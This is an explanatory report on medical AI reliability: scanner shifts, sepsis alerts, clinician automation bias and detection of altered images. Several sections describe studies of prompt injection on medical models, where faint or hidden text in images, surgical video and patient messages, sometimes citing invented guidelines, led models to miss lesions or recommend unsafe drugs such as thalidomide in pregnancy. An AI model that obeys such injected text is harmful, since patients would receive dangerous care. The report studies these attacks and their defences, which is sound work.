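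Text that people could barely see still caused some models to miss lesions. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many with dark grey text on a black background as with clearly visible text. The Claude models missed fewer with the faint text. Claude 3 Opus had a miss rate of 14% with faint text and 69% with clear text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rates of 33% and 58%.

The researchers tried two defences. A reminder to follow high ethical standards reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not significantly help the other models. They also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, perhaps because the second copy received the same altered image.

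A six-month-old model can behave quite differently from its successor, so these 2024 results are weak evidence about current products. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested somewhat newer models and measured errors in both directions. They used ten surgical clips with visible bleeding and ten without, and added text throughout each clip that contradicted what it showed.

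| | Sensitivity, unaltered | Sensitivity, altered | Specificity, unaltered | Specificity, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

As in the skin experiment, the attacker knew the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better than chance, o4-mini-high did no better than chance, and the other two models did worse than chance. Qwen falsely reported bleeding in almost every clip without it.

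The surgical video and skin picture experiments can't show whether models are becoming more or less robust over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more robust than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the surgical videos, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, got every altered skin picture wrong. The two experiments used different text, and blood in a surgical video is easier to recognise than a melanoma. The ten video clips in each group also leave wide margins of error.

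Across eight surgical tasks, including finding polyps and left-behind gauze, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 80% on unaltered clips. It fell to between 71% and 73% when the misleading text appeared only briefly at the start or end, and to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. The attacker could also disguise the text as information from the surgical equipment. On the clips with bleeding, o4-mini-high was misled as easily by the disguised text as by the undisguised text, although the other models resisted the disguised text better.

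Many developers ask models to reason in steps before answering, hoping to reduce mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. With the false text on screen, this raised Qwen's sensitivity from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The intermediate steps were often wrong too, especially those about flow and amount, so a surgeon who read the reasoning would have found an argument for the wrong verdict.

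### Manipulated conversations about treatment

Language models also recommend treatments, and an attacker can change those recommendations through text alone. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models, half of them manipulated and half controls. The conversations covered 12 situations, such as a pregnant woman asking about a drug or a patient wanting an opioid, according to *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, a trade-press summary of the trial.

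In the manipulated conversations, a program inserted hidden text when the patient asked about treatment. Some of this text used the patient's circumstances to make a risky treatment seem suitable. For the most dangerous treatments, the text cited invented guidelines or research. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and rarely did so in the 108 controls. Two of the three models recommended it in every manipulated conversation, and the third did so in 30 of 36.

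The danger of the treatment made little difference. The attack succeeded in every moderate-harm conversation and in 91.7% of those where the harm could be extreme. One extreme-harm scenario involved thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The more resistant model refused to recommend it all three times, and the other two models each recommended it all three times. At the follow-up stage, 69.4% of the manipulated conversations still contained the bad advice.

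These three were lightweight models, which companies sell as cheaper and faster alternatives to their best ones, so the researchers repeated the thalidomide conversation with three flagship models. They added the hidden text to the start of the patient's message before the browser sent it. Two models gave the unsafe recommendation in all five runs, and the third gave it in four of five. A malicious browser extension could insert text the same way without access to the model or the hospital's systems.

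If withholding an unsafe treatment counts as a correct flag, sensitivity under attack was 6 out of 108, or 5.6%. The trial did not test how often the models withheld treatments that patients should have had, so the specificity needed to complete the operating point is unknown. A developer could get a perfect result by making the model refuse all opioids, but patients in severe pain would then go without opioids they need.

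The 108 conversations are also less informative than 108 different cases would be, because they come from 12 situations, each run three times on each of three models. An unusual choice of situations could have shifted the result considerably. The attack worked in nearly all of them, so this matters less for the main finding than for the small differences between categories. For example, the success rate was 83.3% for drugs in pregnancy and 91.7% for opioids, a gap that could easily come from the choice of situations.

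### False statements in clinical notes

A false statement in a patient's notes can mislead a model even without a browser extension or hidden text. Researchers from Mount Sinai in New York and the Mayo Clinic published a study of this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to the website Science-Based Medicine, they gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts with medical information, presenting each case both plainly and with a logical fallacy. The models were far more likely to accept misinformation when it seemed to come from a physician. *Large study tests how AI large language models handle health misinformation* adds that the false claims appeared in realistic clinical notes or in the style of social media posts, and that the models often passed on confident medical language as routine guidance.

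Trusting a discharge note more than a social media post makes sense because the note is more often right. A model that questioned every line would accept no false statements, but nobody would use it. To judge a model fairly, a hospital would need to know both how many false statements the model accepts and how many true ones it rejects. As with the pen marks, a model that trusts notes will do well on average but repeat the mistakes that a second reader should catch, so its agreement with a previous doctor is no evidence that the doctor was right.

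### Ordinary context and the urgency of care

In the test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health described earlier, the kind of context that patients routinely provide changed the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 960 responses in January 2026, within days of the product's launch, from a version based on gpt-5-mini. They asked each variant only once, but the 16 variants of each case show roughly how stable the advice was.

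The tool chose from four levels of urgency, so it has several implied operating points. If only "go to the emergency department" counts as a flag, sensitivity was the 48% given earlier, so 52% of the responses to emergencies advised too little urgency. Specificity was at least 89%, because at most 46 of the 416 responses to clear cases that were not emergencies could have sent the patient there. If any advice to see a doctor counts as a flag, sensitivity was at least 87%, but specificity was only 35%, because the tool told most patients who could have stayed at home to make an appointment.

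The tool chose the middle urgency levels too often, so it underestimated the urgency of emergencies and overestimated that of minor complaints. A hospital could in principle send patients to the emergency department at once whenever the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This would have caught all 33 missed emergencies, but it would also have sent in at least 123 of the patients for whom a visit within 48 hours was right, and reduced specificity to at most 70%.

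Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for the effect of remarks from friends and family in borderline cases. An odds ratio compares the odds of a change with and without the remark. The raw percentages, 13.3% with the remark and 3.3% without, give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, some of which are much easier to shift than others.

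The paper's abstract links this figure to relatives and friends who played symptoms down, but the ratio also covers remarks that were falsely alarming. Only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 responses that shifted after a remark were still clinically acceptable. The result is good evidence that remarks can change the advice, but not that reassurance makes a dangerous delay 12 times as likely.

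Examination and laboratory results had a much larger effect. Adding them reduced the share of responses to minor complaints that recommended too much care from 95.3% to 34.4%. For instance, a negative strep test made a sore throat seem less worrying. The results did not help overall in emergencies, where responses with too little urgency rose from 15 of 32 to 18 of 32, an increase that could be due to chance.

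When the tool had test results, misses fell from 15 to 13 of 16 for the asthma attack but rose from none to five of 16 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Some replies about ketoacidosis called normal potassium and kidney results reassuring, although the condition needs emergency care regardless of those results.

Irrelevant test results could also suppress a safety feature in ChatGPT Health, a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the input described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. The researchers added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven, and ran each with and without test results. The banner appeared for only four of these 14 versions.

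The test may have exaggerated some errors because the tool had to choose one level. A reply that advised an appointment the next day, but hospital at once if breathing got worse, would have counted as a miss. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that an open conversation might produce such hedged advice, but they expect worse results in real use because patients leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

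Results were better in a smaller comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service, missed one. But five cases are weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 48%. The cases also included stroke and sepsis, which are more like the textbook emergencies that ChatGPT Health never missed than like a worsening asthma attack.

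*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found lower error rates, with tools assigning too little urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and too much in 8% to 29%. These rates are not comparable with the 52%, because they are shares of all assessments and the 52% applies only to emergencies. If 5% of a clinic's patients had emergencies and a tool missed 52% of them, those misses would make up only 2.6% of all assessments.

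## What has been observed in hospitals and screening programmes

Observations from real services show how large a shift can be in practice, but they rarely isolate its cause. A hospital may get a new scanner, a different mix of patients and new staff in the same year, whereas researchers running an experiment choose what to change and keep everything else the same.

### Mammograms from unfamiliar scanners

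Roschewitz and colleagues set the model's threshold on images from Hologic scanners. The table shows Youden's index on three makes of scanner that were new to the model, before and after the researchers realigned the scores.

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Images with cancer | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (reference) | UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | | |
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
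| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index of 0.295 on the Giotto scanner means that sensitivity and specificity added up to only 129.5%, but the index alone isn't enough to tell which of them had dropped. As a rough estimate, if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the hypothetical test, and the whole gap between 0.295 and 0.651 came from all scores shifting by the same amount, one rate would have been about 99% and the other about 30%. If specificity was the low one, the model flagged about 70% of the healthy images, which a clinic's staff would notice within a day. If it was sensitivity, the model missed about 70% of the images with cancer. Staff would then see only fewer flags, which they might welcome until the missed cancers came to light.

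The balance also shifted when the researchers tested a second model on microscope slides from two hospitals that stained tissue differently. Youden's index on those slides stayed between 0.859 and 0.868, with or without the correction, so this change did not show up in the index either.

The images came from real patients, but they were stored images and the models were research models, so nobody's care depended on the verdicts.

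### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

The correction, which the researchers call unsupervised prediction alignment, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of images from the old scanner and a batch from the new one. For every score, work out what share of its batch scored at or below it.
2. Match each score from the new scanner to the score from the old scanner that has the same share at or below it, and draw straight lines between the matched points.
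3. Use those lines to convert every later score from the new scanner.

Suppose 90% of images from the old scanner score 0.40 or less, and 90% from the new one score 0.55 or less. The correction turns 0.55 into 0.40, so a threshold of 0.40 again separates the top 10% of images from the rest.

None of this requires a diagnosis, which is an advantage in screening because a missed cancer may not appear for years. Four images from each of 250 women screened on the new scanner were enough to restore the balance. Results were close to their best with 500 women from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old one. Many screening sites see 500 women within days.

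A hospital could get the same classifications by moving the threshold to 0.55 instead of converting the scores. But converting the scores also keeps their meaning, which helps staff who use them to judge how certain a result is. On the unfamiliar scanner, the correction cut the expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, almost the reference level.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated changes over time, with 250 women a week and a correction refitted weekly to the previous two weeks of images. In one simulation, a software update made the images sharper, which abruptly changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The correction soon restored the balance. In the first week after an update, however, the correction is based entirely on images from before the update, so about 250 women would get verdicts from scores not yet corrected for it.

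### When the patients change too

After the correction, the model flags the same share of images from the new scanner as it did from the old one. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that this is right only if the share of patients with the disease is also about the same.

A correction that holds the share of flagged patients constant can cause missed findings when disease prevalence changes. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold in a screening service where 1% of people have the disease, and the system flags 16.5% of everyone screened. The hospital then installs a new scanner in a clinic for people with symptoms, where 10% have the disease. The scanner doesn't affect the scores, but the system flags 22.7% of patients because more of them have the disease. The correction raises the threshold to bring the share back to 16.5%, as if the scanner had caused the increase. Sensitivity falls from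 84.1% to 76.2%, and specificity rises from 84.1% to 90.1%. For every 1,000 people with the disease, the correction causes 79 additional missed findings.

Small differences in the proportion of images showing cancer do little harm. In the scanner study, 2.5% of the reference images showed cancer, compared with 1.8% or 1.9% of images from the other makes. In the hypothetical test, a drop from 2.5% to 1.8% would make the correction move each rate by about half a percentage point. The assumption therefore seems safe for screening programmes with similar populations, but unsafe for a move from screening to a symptom clinic.

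If the hospital knows the disease prevalence at the new site, it can pick reference cases with the same prevalence before matching the scores. But it cannot tell from the scores alone whether prevalence has changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the same matching procedure as a way to detect a change in prevalence, because the two score distributions should coincide if prevalence is stable. However, a new scanner can also make the distributions differ. If prevalence rises and the scanner lowers scores, the two effects could even cancel out, leaving the distributions much the same.

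A change in prevalence needs a different correction, because the scanner correction assumes that prevalence has stayed the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) finds, across 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring such a change leaves models miscalibrated and thresholds suboptimal. It proposes adjusting the model using an estimate of the new prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other explanations.

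### Google's mammography system in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, observed a shift of this kind as it happened. The researchers, many of them at Google, ran Google's system at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. It processed 9,266 women's mammograms soon after the scans, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

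They had chosen a threshold for each service from older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks they saw that the software's recall rate was far too high compared with the first human reader's, and raised both thresholds.

| | Software, first threshold | First reader, same period | Software, second threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
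| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The first period covered 3,678 women. At these rates the software would have recalled about 440 of them and the first readers about 175. Most of the extra women would probably not have gone to a clinic, because the programme sends disagreements between readers to arbitration. But at least 264 cases would have needed arbitration, which would take nearly ten hours at the 132 seconds per case that the researchers assume. Having a second person read all 3,678 mammograms would take about 26 hours, so arbitration caused by the badly placed threshold would have used up more than a third of the time the software was meant to save.

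The aim was to keep the software's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The new threshold narrowly met this target at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points. It is also unclear how many cancers the higher thresholds would have missed, because routine care found only 73 cancers across both services and both periods.

The software ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the London and the older data. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong.

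An AUC of 0.98 also overstates how well the software finds cancers that people miss. It is based only on cancers found within three months, and in a silent study those are mainly the ones the human readers found. In the older data, the software's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at that screening round. When Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the software's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. The software's specificity was about 94% either way.

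### Several causes at once

The scanners are one likely cause of the shift in London. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women scanned on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of the 77,840 scanned on its predecessor. Performance was broadly consistent across Hologic, Siemens and GE, so comparing only manufacturers would not have revealed this difference between models.

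The 10.9% is close to the first recall rates in London, but the similarity is only suggestive. Each London service had its own threshold, and the women in the older data were not randomly assigned to scanners. If the newer machines were in places where more women had cancer or unusual breast tissue, some of the extra recalls would be due to differences between the women rather than between the scanners.

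Kelly and colleagues name two more causes. Human readers had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the software. The mix of cases also changed during the study, with more cancers in the second period than the first.

A change in who attends can alter the gap between the software's recall rate and the first readers', even if the software and the readers behave as before. In the older data, 14% of the women were attending for the first time. First readers recalled 11.8% of these women and about 4.5% of the others, because first-time attenders had no earlier mammogram to compare with the new one. The software recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders and about 6.4% of the others. Overall, its recall rate was one percentage point higher than the first readers'. If 30% of the women had been first-time attenders, both rates would have been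 between 6.6% and 6.7%, and the gap would have disappeared. A campaign to invite new women could therefore cause a service to hit its target for the threshold.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to scan the same women on both machines, which would mean extra radiation, or process the same raw images with the old and new software. The sharpening simulation described above comes close to the second approach. It isolates the effect of image processing, but the researchers chose the amount of sharpening, so it can't show how large an effect a real update would have.

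### Sepsis alerts before the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, supplies hundreds of US hospitals with a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

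Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught. The other 183 cases amounted to one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. A new threshold cannot fix this, because an AUC that low means the model ranks patients poorly and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. In the scanner studies, the scores had stayed in the same order, so a new threshold could correct the shift.

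A model's measured performance can change with how sepsis and its onset are defined, so the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's does not show that the model got worse when it moved to a new hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. The two analyses also differed on when sepsis begins.

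### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

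| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a share of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were new or whose scores had risen.

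It is less certain that those alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), calls them spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of its writers chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, so the letter is good evidence of why the hospital acted, but it gives no count of false alarms. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified patients who were in danger.

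Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to it for bacterial infection. Nurses might reasonably call an alert false if it gave no new information about a patient they already knew was critically ill with a virus.

The scanner correction would have been a poor remedy here because it would have forced the share of patients with an alert back to 9%, or about 620 alerts a day, however ill the patients were. The thermometers were accurate, but the meaning of a fever had changed. Switching the alerts off avoided that mistake but left patients with bacterial sepsis without alerts.

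### The sepsis model since 2021

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that studies of Epic's original sepsis model at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

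*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that it did better than the original at all four. Each system had used the original for live alerts until it switched to the new version, so Michigan must have turned its alerts back on after April 2020. The table shows the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

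| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Part of the reason is local training, which in effect gave the four hospitals four different models. The patients also differed. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and cases that begin later in a hospital stay are harder to predict.

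The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

In live use, an alert can also influence the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A false alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, and if the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the study would count the alarm as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that the new version added little to this effect, but the earlier alerts could already have had the same influence.

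According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Motives for manipulation

According to the 2021 letter on dataset shift, hospitals record sepsis more often because insurers pay differently for it than for other causes of death. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that the same incentives could lead to deliberate attacks.

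A hypothetical example shows how billing fraud might escalate. An insurer will pay to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic first sends photographs of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, the clinic sends the right photograph with an invisible alteration that changes the model's classification. The line between fraud and ordinary practice can be unclear, because rotating an image by a certain angle can also change the classification, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

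Doctors might also alter a note to help a patient. Insurers in the United States have used risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the drug might add phrases or codes that lower the score. In a hypothetical example, the doctor writes "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse", and the patient's predicted risk changes from high to low, although the note is still true. The change corrects a false alarm if the doctor is right about the patient, but causes a missed finding if the doctor is wrong.

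A drug company could gain from missed findings in a clinical trial. In *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, Ridley summarises an early version of this argument, in which a model measures tumours on chest scans and the company needs to alter only the scans taken after treatment. In the hypothetical test, lowering every post-treatment score by 0.5 would make a useless drug appear to have cleared the disease in 15% of patients. This would work only if regulators accepted a model's output as a trial result. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had only expressed interest in doing so.

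### Has anyone attacked a clinical model in use?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that sophisticated attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", although cruder manipulation of records was extremely common. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said at the time that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. Neither reported a systematic search for such attacks. Both statements predate the widespread use of chatbots built on large language models, and they don't show whether anyone has attacked a clinical model since 2019.

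A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had occurred. An altered image may look normal, and specialists may disagree about the right answer in a borderline case. Unless the hospital stored a digital fingerprint when it took the image, an investigator has nothing to compare it with. The people best placed to report an attack may also have gained from it, such as a clinic that received a payment or a patient who received a prescription.

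An attack might not show up in a hospital's statistics. Someone who altered one mammogram in 100 could change the software's recall rate by at most one percentage point. At service 1 in London, the first readers' recall rate changed by almost that much between the two periods, and that change could have been due to chance.

Attacks on models may in fact be rare, because simpler fraud still works. A clinic that can send a photograph of another patient's mole does not need to compute invisible noise, and a billing department can add a code without knowing anything about the model that processes it. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about how fraud escalates, sophisticated attacks become worthwhile only once insurers have blocked the easier methods.

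## Studies of clinicians who read with a misled system

Most clinical software gives its result to a clinician, who makes the decision. Patients are therefore affected by the joint operating point, which is the sensitivity and specificity of the clinician and the system together. When the system is wrong, the clinician may still reach the right verdict or may pass the error on to the patient. The clinician can also amplify the error, as happens with alert fatigue.

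How much of a shift reaches patients depends on how heavily the clinician relies on the system. Let *s* be the system's sensitivity. Let *a* be the share of diseased cases that the clinician recognises when the system flags them, and *b* the share that the clinician recognises when the system clears them. Then

joint sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If *s* falls while *a* and *b* stay the same, joint sensitivity falls by (*a* − *b*) times the drop in *s*. If the clinician ignores the software, *a* equals *b* and joint sensitivity does not change. If the clinician never looks at cleared cases, *b* is zero and joint sensitivity falls by almost as much as *s*.

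In the hypothetical test, a scanner that lowers every score by 0.5 reduces the system's sensitivity from 84.1% to 69.1%. If the clinician catches 95% of the cases the system flags (*a*) and 65% of the cases it misses (*b*), joint sensitivity falls only from 90.2% to 85.7%, so the clinician offsets 70% of the system's drop. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Researchers measure how much clinicians rely on a system by deliberately giving them wrong results.

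### Wrong results on chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without help in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but a member of the research team had chosen them. Twelve of these results were wrong. Eight flagged people without cancer, and four cleared people with it. The table covers only those 12 patients.

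| | Missed findings (4 falsely cleared) | False alarms (8 falsely flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept on file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI result was kept on file and no box was shown, the radiologists still found two-thirds of the cancers the AI had missed, but they overruled only 14% of its false flags. That share was low partly because of the X-rays themselves, since the radiologists would have sent about half of the people it falsely flagged for a scan without any AI result.

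Radiologists may worry that a lawyer could later find a record of their disagreement with the software. False alarms did fall when they believed nobody would keep the result (*p* = 0.03), but the drop in missed findings could be chance (*p* = 0.13). With the box, missed findings fell significantly (*p* = 0.04) but false alarms did not (*p* = 0.19).

The radiologists missed fewer findings in the session with boxes, which is odd because the falsely cleared X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for the falsely cleared ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. The analysis includes only five radiologists because the sixth had partly guessed the study's purpose. The rates of missed findings come from 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence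 interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

When the supposed AI was right, the radiologists did better than they had without it. The net effect of such software therefore depends on its error rate, which a new scanner can change without any warning to the radiologist.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A simulated AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5%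 among very experienced ones.

Very experienced readers better resisted the software's errors in a test of a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed nine readers 20 scans, with and without the software's marks. Half the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

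Inexperienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present at 63.3% of the falsely marked places when they read without the marks, and at 23.3% when they saw them. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Very experienced readers were certain at 63.3% of these places with or without the marks, and their MRI recommendations fell from 8 to 6. Each group had only three readers, so one cautious person could have changed these figures considerably.

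For the inexperienced readers, the software moved the joint operating point much as an upward common shift would. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance. A hospital might well accept the extra scans because these readers found more aneurysms than they would have alone.

The test provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses, because Kim and colleagues chose the scans for their true and false marks. Many of the readers assumed the maker had tuned the product for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might overlook. If a new scanner lowered the software's scores, that assumption would be wrong and the readers would have no reason to revise it. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a mark even if they doubted it.

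### Readers who move towards the software's threshold

A system can influence a reader's operating point without being wrong about a particular case. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without Lunit's software and six weeks later with it. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion settled every case that either flagged. The software used the threshold of 40 mentioned earlier.

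| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

With the software, the radiologists' detection and false-recall rates both moved towards the software's own. They missed 39 cancers they had found without it, found 16 they had previously missed, and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 1% of whom had cancer, the same rates would mean six fewer cancers found and about 1,850 fewer false recalls. That is about 300 false recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed, which is a good exchange even under the US weight of 162.

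A working service could not expect that exchange, because its radiologists would not start from a specificity of 67%. The original readers had recalled only 2% of the healthy women. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and became more willing to recall women. Another weakness is that everyone read without the software first.

When readers changed a verdict after seeing the software's result, they almost always changed it from positive to negative. The first reader did this 66 times and made the opposite change twice; the second did it 102 times and made the opposite change four times. Of the women whose verdicts were changed to negative, 25 for the first reader and 32 for the second had cancer. If a software update had set the threshold wrongly, readers this responsive to the software would probably have shifted their own thresholds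 too. Double reading and consensus gave limited protection because everyone involved saw the same AI result.

### Recognising altered images

A clinician who could recognise an altered image would know to distrust both the image and the software's output. The five Pittsburgh radiologists mentioned earlier recognised 29% to 71% of the mammograms with cancer added or removed. Zhou and colleagues then trained them with 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and tested them on new images.

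| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images recognised, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Each pair of rates is also an operating point, where the finding is "altered". After training, Reader 2 recognised more fakes but also called more real images altered, so the shares of fakes and real images correctly identified still added up to about 115%. Training had moved that reader's threshold without making the reader better at telling the images apart. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 5 got worse, with a total below the 100% expected from guessing.

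Even Reader 4's reports of altered images would be mostly wrong if alterations were rare. With 100 altered images among 10,000, that reader's first results imply 71 correct reports and 594 false ones, so about one report in nine would be right. Half the images in the test were altered, and the readers knew they had to judge whether each image was real, whereas a radiologist with a full list of patients is looking for cancer.

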